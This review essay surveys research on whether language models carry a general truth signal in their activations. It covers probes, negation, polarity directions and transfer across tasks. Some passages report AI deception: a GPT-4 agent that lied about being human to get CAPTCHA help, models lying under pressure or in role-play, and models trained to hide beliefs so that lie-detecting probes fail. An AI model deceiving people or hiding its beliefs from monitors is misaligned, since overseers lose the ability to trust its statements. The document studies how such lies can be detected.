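# Is There a Single Truth Signal Inside Language Models, or Do Researchers Read a Human Idea of Truth into Them?

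## What it means to look for truth inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text. While it processes a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France", it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can often use to work out whether the sentence is true. They disagree about what this shows. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took it as evidence that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements in one general way, whether the statements are about the locations of cities or Spanish vocabulary. Other researchers think that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth", as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) summarise this view in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. A third view is that truth is a human category that researchers bring to the sentences when they label them. Some also hold that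 a model's behaviour is enough to justify talk of its beliefs, whether or not anyone finds a signal inside it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) defends such talk as a useful abstraction where it makes a model's different outputs predictable.

Much of the interest is practical. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent built on its GPT-4 model needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The agent wrote in its working notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then claimed to be a human with impaired vision. People could detect this lie by reading the notes. If they could read truth off a model's internal computations, they might also catch lies that leave no notes behind.

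### From text to activations

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To generate longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

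The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, which many of these experiments use, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. The last token, usually the full stop, can draw on the whole sentence, so most studies of truth look at its activation.

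Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model gets the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its computations) to make the actual next token more probable. The passages come from all kinds of writers, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to predict them by learning to simulate many different characters, or personas. The result of this stage is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforcing helpful, accurate replies. In the view of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, this refines one persona among the many that the model can still produce.

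Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether a geographer or a flat-earther wrote it. Some sceptics conclude that a bare language model knows nothing, because it only continues sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and the way to study it is to look at the activations.

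That requires access to them, which is why most of the experiments use models whose parameters anyone can download. Most models in the studies discussed here have between 2 and 70 billion parameters and are far smaller than the strongest current systems. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes carried over better to new kinds of statement in larger models, so a failure in a small model may be weak evidence about a large one.

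### Probes and directions

The basic tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that computes a score from an activation:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its matching weight. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) can convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and w is an arrow in that space. When the activations for true statements lie further along the arrow than those for false ones, w is a truth direction.

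Researchers find w from sentences they have already labelled true or false. Many use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark prefer this difference-of-means direction because logistic regression tilts w away from the direction along which truth varies if the model encodes another property along a direction that is not at right angles to truth. The tilt keeps the other property from interfering, which helps sort the sentences.

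This example shows the steps with two numbers per activation instead of thousands. Two true statements have activations (3,1) and (2,2), and two false ones have (0,1) and (1,2). The true statements average (2.5, 1.5) and the false ones (0.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (2,0). The midpoint between the averages is (1.5, 1.5), and setting b = −3 gives it a score of zero. A new statement with activation (2.2, 0) scores 2 × 2.2 + 0 × 0 − 3 = 1.4, so the probe classifies it as true, with a probability of about 0.8. The second number doesn't affect the result. The arithmetic would be the same if the first number measured how familiar a sentence is and the familiar sentences in the sample happened to be the true ones.

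Researchers mostly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. In the example it is 1, because both true statements outscore both false ones; guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups cleanly but scores the false items higher. This can happen when researchers measure transfer, which means training a probe on one set of statements and testing it on another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell to about 0.

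Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe could separate true statements from false ones without relying on anything the model had learned. They replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals. On held-out statements, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four when the model had its real parameters. So the model's training produces the separation. The test doesn't show which property the probes use, because any property that goes along with truth in the animal sentences would give the same result.

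A probe shows only that information is present in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, experimenters change the activations. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and let the remaining layers run to see whether the output changes. Adding (2,0) to the false statement at (0,1) moves it to (2,1), on the "true" side. If a real model relies on that direction, it should now treat the statement as true. In ablation, they remove a direction. Setting the first number to zero in the example puts both the true and the false statements at (0,1) and (0,2), so no probe could tell them apart. If the model had relied on that direction, it should do worse at tasks that depend on the difference.

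### Truth, correctness, honesty and belief

A statement is true if it fits the facts, whoever wrote it. Correctness concerns the model's own answer to a question. A model's beliefs are whatever it takes to be true, and it is honest when it says what it believes. Researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to take something to be true.

An arithmetic example shows the difference between a correct answer, an honest answer and an internal response to true input. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, describes a model that incorrectly answers "What is 14 x 14?" with 197. Asked in a separate turn whether its answer is right, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. If that endorsement counts as belief, the model believes a falsehood and has answered honestly. Now suppose a user insists on 196, and the model writes 196 to please the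 user although it would still endorse 197 when asked neutrally. That answer is correct but dishonest. If a researcher instead feeds the model the sentence "14 x 14 = 196" and probes its activations, the model hasn't answered anything, and the researcher is testing only whether its activations differ between true and false input.

The separation also shows up in measurements. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. It measures accuracy by comparing this belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing it with what the model states under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

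Role-play makes belief harder to identify, because one model can speak for many characters. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. The default assistant replied that the landing was real. Told "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", the same model replied that the government had faked it on a Hollywood set. The reply is false, but it agrees with what the character believes. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie, because they define lying by the stance the default assistant takes when it has no incentive to lie. Ren and colleagues require an intent to make someone believe the falsehood, and they exclude obvious role-play from their benchmark. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the standard philosophical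 definitions do not count role-play as lying either. A detector that does not flag the Moon reply would therefore be wrong by von Klinski and colleagues' definition but right by the standard philosophical ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for belief inside the model. For them, a belief would be an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to determine its output. Such a tag might not match the model's answer under neutral questioning, or its later judgment of its own answer.

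Researchers often measure one of these things and call it another. Williams and colleagues note that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose 2023 paper was among the first on truth probes, decoded the truth of input sentences but titled the paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Poulis and colleagues use "truthfulness" and "correctness" interchangeably, though they distinguish the truth of input sentences from the correctness of a model's outputs. According to Ren and colleagues, many benchmarks that claim to measure honesty measure accuracy, so a model appears more honest merely because it has more knowledge. Marks and Tegmark define "truth" more strictly than most, as the factuality of simple statements, and explicitly exclude question answering, deception and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly.

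The loose naming affects how one reads the results. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025) applied probes trained on ready-made true and false sentences to the models' own answers, and concluded that such probes may pick up a model's belief, which can differ from the facts. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers were correct, then followed it through conversations in which a user reacts to the model's answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it stuck to a wrong one, so the score tracked the answer the model ended up with. This pattern had some support in one other model, but in four more it did not hold up on new questions.

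### One signal or several, the model's or the researcher's

The debate centers on two questions. The first is whether a model has a single truth signal for every kind of statement or several that each work for a few kinds. The second is whether the model itself distinguishes true from false and uses that distinction, or whether researchers impose it when they sort sentences into true and false and then search thousands of dimensions for something that matches.

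Whether a language model has a single truth signal is a separate question from whether researchers read a human idea of truth into it. Williams and colleagues take a distinction from philosophy that helps to keep the two apart. The vehicle of a representation is the internal pattern that carries the information, and its content is what the pattern represents. Researchers can count vehicles without knowing their content. A single direction might sort statements about cities, numbers and medicine without error and still represent "widely accepted" rather than "true", because the two coincide on any set of settled facts. A model might also have one signal for arithmetic and another for geography and rely on both whenever it answers, in which case the signals would be the model's own even though neither is general.

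Experiments can also find a general truth direction in a model without showing that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, using many kinds of truth and lying at once, and obtained a direction that worked well on all of them. Steering along such a general direction slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised it. The model may therefore not have been using the general direction.

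## The case for one general truth signal

Researchers who believe in a single truth signal think that a capable model computes whether a sentence is true while processing it, and records the result along one direction in its activations, whatever the topic or grammar. If they are right, a probe trained on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about Spanish words, and shifting the activations along the probe's direction should change which sentences the model labels true. Early probes supported this view by working on new topics, but then failed on sentences containing the word "not". Much of the later case grew out of attempts to explain that failure.

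### The trouble with "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. The probe was a small neural network, so it could pick up patterns that no single direction captures. They trained it on two models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and compared five layers of each, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes. To check that the probe hadn't just learned facts about one subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, where it did well.

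In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. On topics left out of the training, their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer. When the researchers inserted negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%. About half of the negated statements were true, so random guessing would have been more accurate.

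Levinstein and Herrmann tried again after adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the facts they were testing. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. They also gave conceptual reasons to expect this of probes trained on labelled sentences.

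A probe that had detected nothing relevant to the negated sentences would score about 50%. This one scored 37%, misclassifying most of them, so it was responding to something that negation partly reverses.

### Cleaner data and larger models

Marks and Tegmark responded by using simpler sentences. They built each dataset from a fixed template and kept to facts the models had very likely learned. The datasets contained 1,496 statements placing a city in a country, 354 translating a Spanish word, 1,980 like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and 1,980 like "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four". They added negated versions of the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they used three collections of more varied and sometimes ambiguous claims from earlier work. They tested the 2023 Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion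 parameters.

To find where a model might store a truth signal, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt with two city statements already marked true or false and a third for the model to mark. In one run the third statement was "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which is false. In the other, they changed "Chicago" to "Toronto" to make it true. They copied activations from the true run into the false run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". The activations with a strong effect were those over the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those that directly encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the activations at the end of the statement hold its truth value, and they trained their probes there.

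They then plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, both kinds of comparison separated along a shared direction. City statements and their negations showed a similar change across the layers of the 13B model. The directions separating true from false statements in the two sets were opposite in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and finally roughly the same.

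Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models and early layers represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could rely on this association and would then misclassify negated sentences. Larger models, they suggest, go on to compute a more abstract property that true affirmative and true negated sentences share.

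The transfer tests fit this account. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites did better on other datasets than probes trained on only one of the two sets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly with each of three training methods. "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-two" and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" have little in common except that each can be true or false. However, difference-of-means probes trained on city statements and their negations transferred poorly in the 70B model, and the experimenters couldn't explain why.

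Negated statements help to rule out the possibility that the probes detect how probable a sentence is, since true sentences are often probable too. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 across the negated Spanish statements, against +0.95 across the affirmative ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. These probes worked on the affirmative Spanish statements but did worse than chance where the more probable statements tended to be false.

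The interventions tested whether the models use the direction. The experimenters again gave a model two marked examples and a Spanish statement to mark. They then added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model favored "TRUE" as strongly for false statements as it normally did for true ones. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises the average for false ones to 0.5. The effect is then (0.5 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.79.

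In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction computed from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for switching the model's verdicts from false to true and 0.97 for switching them from true to false. A logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52. Although the difference-of-means direction came from sentences about cities, it changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, which is hard to explain if it encodes only geography.

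However, a comparison with text probability weakens this result. A difference-of-means direction computed from likely and unlikely text, rather than true and false statements, still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability closely match in the affirmative Spanish statements they used. A test on negated statements would have better separated truth from probability. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

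### A general direction and a polarity direction

Marks and Tegmark showed that including negated sentences in training helps, but it remained unclear whether their probes had found one truth direction or had combined one for affirmative sentences with another for negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a simple model of the activations that settles how the two are related:

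activation = topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p, the polarity, is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but negation reverses this order.

Suppose each activation has two numbers after the topic average is subtracted, with t_G = (1,0) and t_P = (0,2). A true affirmative statement then has the activation t_G + t_P = (1,2), and a false one has (−1,−2). Negation flips the sign of t_P, so a true negated statement has the activation (1,−2) and a false one has (−1,2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a direction proportional to (1,2). The table compares the probe's scores with scores along t_G.

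| Statement | Activation | Score along (1,2) | Score along (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | (1,2) | 5 | 1 |
| "Paris is in Japan" (false) | (−1,−2) | −5 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Japan" (true) | (1,−2) | −3 | 1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | (−1,2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe classifies every sentence it was trained on correctly but gets every negated one wrong, for an AUROC of 0 on the negated sentences. The same activations also contain a direction that separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. Training on equal numbers of each finds this direction because the polarity components cancel, so the true statements average (1,0) and the false ones average (−1,0).

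The balance of affirmative and negated statements matters. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones. In this example, that mixture would move the learned direction only from (1,2) to about (1,1.87), and the probe would still reverse true and false on negated sentences. Their probe was a neural network, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but it suggests why adding so few negations helped little.

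The two-dimensional model also accounts for the shifting angles that Marks and Tegmark saw. The truth direction is t_G + t_P for affirmative sentences and t_G − t_P for negated ones, so their dot product is the squared length of t_G minus the squared length of t_P. If the polarity-sensitive part, t_P, is longer, as in the example, the two directions are broadly opposite. If the lengths are equal, they are at right angles, and if the general part, t_G, is longer, they broadly agree. A probe trained on affirmative sentences can therefore reverse, drop to chance or transfer well on negated ones, even though a general direction exists in all three cases. The outcome depends partly on the layer, and the two-dimensional model does not hold equally well in all layers.

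Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions to activations from layer 12 of the assistant version of Llama-3-8B, leaving out one of six topics each time and testing on that topic. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on most negated ones. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and the base version of Llama-3-8B. True and false number comparisons separated only along the general direction, as if the model represented them without polarity. Bürger and colleagues therefore prefer this description to one with separate affirmative and negated directions.

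They built a classifier on the general direction, with a threshold that adjusts to a sentence's polarity. It got 94% of statements right on unseen topics, no better than ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data. It did better than logistic regression, 75% against 70%, on sentences joined with "and" or "or", which it had not seen in training.

The most ambitious test in *Truth is Universal* used lies that the model itself told. In one scenario, the model wrote the lines of an estate agent who badly needs a sale and knows that the house has termites. When a buyer asked about bugs, the model had the agent deny knowing of any. The classifier, trained on short sentences about cities and chemical symbols, sorted such replies into lies and truthful answers with 95% accuracy in the preprint and 94% in the conference version. Logistic regression reached 79% in the preprint.

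These figures cover only the 104 of 208 replies that Bürger judged to be clear lies or clear truths. Accuracy on ambiguous lies was 68%. The model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to, so the classifier might also have been detecting the incentive. Bürger and colleagues found 90% accuracy on honest replies given despite an incentive, but there were only six. Besides, the estate agent knows about the termites, so the facts and the speaker's beliefs agree. Bürger later worked with von Klinski and colleagues to test eight probes on 8,916 replies from models playing characters with false beliefs, and many of the probes failed.

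The two directions captured over 60% of the truth-related variation once Bürger and colleagues had averaged out differences between topics and between individual sentences. Adding "and" and "or" sentences did not reveal a third direction of comparable size. But when they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements. That probe relied on features that go along with truth within a single topic, and it didn't transfer to other topics. So their evidence supports a general signal alongside local ones, and a carelessly trained probe can easily learn the local ones instead.

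### Training on more kinds of text

If narrow training data make a probe learn features specific to those data, varied data should push it towards features the datasets share. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. (A hyperplane is the flat boundary on which a linear probe's score is zero.) They gathered 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from trivia questions to turning tables of data into sentences, a much wider range than in earlier experiments. They paired correct outputs with incorrect ones, taking wrong answers from multiple-choice lists for some tasks and having GPT-4 write convincing false ones for others. Their probes therefore learned to tell correct from incorrect responses, a wider category than the plain factual statements of the earlier experiments.

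The first test followed the usual practice of training a probe on one dataset. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people and models often answer with common misconceptions, got 82% right on held-out questions from the same collection. On eight datasets from other tasks it averaged 54%, close to chance. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63%.

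Training the probe on many datasets raised its accuracy to about 70% on sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries, none of which had appeared in training. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough for high performance. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the tasks share a representation of truthfulness. If the probe were memorising the quirks of each dataset, training on more datasets should not have improved its accuracy on new tasks.

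Still, 70% leaves a lot unexplained. The probe's input was also broader than a single layer's activation. Liu and colleagues selected the most informative attention heads (the parallel attention units within each layer) for each of 41 datasets and joined their outputs into one long list. A single boundary in that combined space can draw on several signals from different parts of the model, so the result is stronger evidence for a usable common boundary than for one internal direction.

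### Which models show it

Bao and colleagues attributed the failures on negation more to the models than to the probes. In eight models, from Llama-2-7B to the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B, they trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested each probe on negated versions of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its assistant version. In the stronger models, results differed little across four kinds of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's neural network design.

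Success here means only an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe could pass and still make many mistakes. Failure is also hard to interpret. In the worked example, a probe trained on affirmative statements scores 0 on negated ones even though a general direction exists. In terms of the model proposed by Bürger and colleagues, the test measures whether the general part outweighs the polarity-sensitive part. The general part seems to do so more often in more capable language models. Llama-2-7B had a further weakness, in that it separated true and false statements well only in the Spanish translations and little on the other topics.

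Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on more complex text in Llama-3.1-8B. When two statements were joined by "and" or "or", the probes did better than chance on every topic, though they did worse with "or" on three topics. Bao and colleagues report that the same probes also worked on question answering, including questions where the relevant information came from a passage in the prompt. This supports the general view because a question followed by an answer looks quite different from a declarative sentence, so we would not expect a signal tied to the sentence template to carry over.

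The trend continues well beyond Llama 2, though the evidence concerns lying and not the truth of sentences a model reads. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. Capability seems to make the signal easier to find in ordinary cases without making it reliable in models trained this way.

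### Why predicting text might produce a truth signal

Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text, so supporters of the general view must explain why a truth signal would help. Two groups have offered explanations, both based on the observation that truths and falsehoods don't occur at random. A writer who has just claimed that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that can detect whether a passage is mostly true or false will therefore predict the rest of it better.

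Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They looked for the pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened or certain not to have. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect evidence at best, since an accurate article can also report that something did not happen.

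They then built a simple artificial dataset to test whether co-occurrence alone is enough to produce a truth signal. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct; otherwise both are random. When a model that has memorised the correct attributes reaches the second subject, it can check whether the first attribute was correct and use the result to predict whether the second will be too.

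The benefit is easy to calculate. Without the check, the best the model can do is give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. With it, the model can be nearly certain in truthful texts and spread its bets in the others. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction error is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

measured in bits. At ρ = 0.5 this is 1 bit per prediction, which amounts to doubling the probability of the actual token on (geometric) average. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits. Even so, a one-layer model trained on texts that were 99% truthful learned to separate true from false. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500, at roughly the time when the model stopped confidently predicting correct attributes in false texts.

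The model computes the signal by comparing the attribute it predicts with the one in the text. Their contributions to the activation largely cancel when the two match, but both remain when they differ, which makes the activation longer. Normalisation then rescales every activation to a standard length. Suppose the model's prediction for the second attribute contributes 1 to the activation, and a mismatch adds 2 at right angles to it. After a true statement, the prediction keeps its full size of 1. After a false one, the total length is √5, so normalisation shrinks the prediction to about 0.45, which makes the model's prediction less confident. The same rescaling lets a linear probe separate true texts from false ones.

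Ravfogel and colleagues checked some consequences of this mechanism in Llama-3-8B, though they don't claim that large models use this exact mechanism. After two false sentences about the languages people speak, the model gave the correct answer in a new sentence about 4.5 times less probability than after two true ones. Steering along the truth direction in layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. When they trained small models on English sentences, the models again memorised first and developed a truth signal later.

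But they trained each of those models on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left transfer between relations for later research. The experiments therefore show how a truth signal can arise but give little evidence about whether it would be general. In the miniature world, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data, so a false claim that most texts repeat would count as true.

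In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain truthfulness in terms of the sources that produce text. Public health agencies and serious newspapers tend to be truthful on many subjects, share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that learns to predict their text can group them into a truthful persona. It can then infer from a passage's wording whether it comes from that persona, and continue it in the same way.

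To test this, Joshi and colleagues asked Alpaca, an assistant built on an early Llama model, the questions in TruthfulQA, and trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%, modest but better than guessing. Since no answer existed yet, it must have used something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers on the others from 39% to 74%, as judged by another model. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Because the questions were factually unrelated, they concluded that training had switched the model towards a persona it already had. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers brought a much smaller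 improvement, from 54% to 59%, which was within the margin of error. They also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, which a model could learn without becoming more truthful.

Their arithmetic experiment gives cleaner evidence. They invented operators with a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and trained small models on equations from several imaginary authors. In one version, some authors were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong. In another, each author was right about a different set of operators, so no group of authors was generally truthful. In the first version, probes trained on half the operators were better at predicting whether the model's answers on the other half were truthful.

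The models' own answers followed the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues introduced an author who was right about three operators and had the model continue that author's equations with a fourth. The model tended to give the correct result if its training data contained generally truthful authors, and the wrong one if it didn't. In the second case, the training author most similar to the new one was wrong about the fourth operator. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the activations for either kind of author, so the model apparently computed both and then output one depending on the author.

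The two accounts overlap but make different predictions. The persona account predicts that a signal can appear before a passage makes any factual claim, and that it should weaken if truthful sources share no features. The comparison mechanism needs a claim and a memorised fact to check it against, so it should appear later in training than the facts, and it should work even when true and false texts have the same style. Ravfogel and colleagues designed their miniature world without stylistic cues for this reason.

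Both accounts imply that whether a model learns one truth signal or several depends on its training text. A general signal is useful when accuracy on one subject predicts accuracy on another. If writers are reliable about chemistry but unreliable about history, a model gains more from tracking each subject separately. The arithmetic models trained on text from authors with similarly uneven accuracy showed no consistent general signal.

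## The case for several separate truth signals

A model might keep several truth signals because its sources vary in reliability, and also because different claims require different kinds of checking. Recalling one fact is enough to check that Paris is in France, but checking that (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 requires calculating an intermediate result. If separate mechanisms do these checks, each may leave its own trace in the activations, and a probe trained on one trace would miss the others. The main evidence for this view is that probes often fail to transfer.

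### Errors in a model's own answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied models' own free-form answers. They gave ten sets of questions to the base and assistant versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The questions included trivia, film roles, mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews and common-sense puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. They compared each answer with a reference answer and trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether the answer was right.

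The probes' performance depended heavily on which token they read. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply with a long sentence in which only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. In the assistant version of Mistral-7B, probes on the last token of the reply reached an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 0.74 on mathematics. Probes on the last token of the exact answer reached 0.85 and 0.92.

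Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5. This could reflect a general truth signal, but a probe that detected only the model's confidence would also transfer, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. To check for this, the researchers built a baseline from the model's outputs alone. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The baseline was the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer, so it was low if the model was unsure of any part. It reached an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA in the Mistral assistant. A probe trained on another task that scored 0.70 there would seem to transfer but would do worse than this baseline.

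Once Orgad and colleagues subtracted the baseline, little transfer remained, even though their scoring favored the general view. They counted a reversed probe as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Probes still transferred mostly between tasks that need similar skills, for example from one fact-recall dataset to another or from one common-sense dataset to another. The researchers therefore called the information "skill-specific" and the representation of truthfulness "multifaceted", with a separate mechanism for each notion of truth. They could not explain some patterns, such as a one-way transfer from trivia to mathematics.

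Subtracting the baseline shows that transferred probes are rarely better than confidence, but a weaker probe could still contain information that confidence lacks. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this by combining the two within single tasks, for a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding activations to the output information raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task where the output information was already close to perfect. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. Confidence therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what such probes detect. Neither result shows whether the rest is common to different tasks.

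Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues also suggests that probes detect the model's confidence. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. For questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, they reached only 0.59 to 0.67. We would expect this difference if the probes mainly detect uncertainty, because a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer shows little uncertainty.

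### Directions that differ from task to task

A failed transfer does not show why the probe failed, so Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) examined the probes' directions to find the reason in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They also probed the correctness of models' own answers, using seven question sets and three assistant models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their main results concern the last layer of Qwen-2.5-7B.

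Azizian and colleagues compared probes by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of general-knowledge questions, scored above 0.7 and also transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with successful transfer, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation. The paper describes cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, which is imprecise because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

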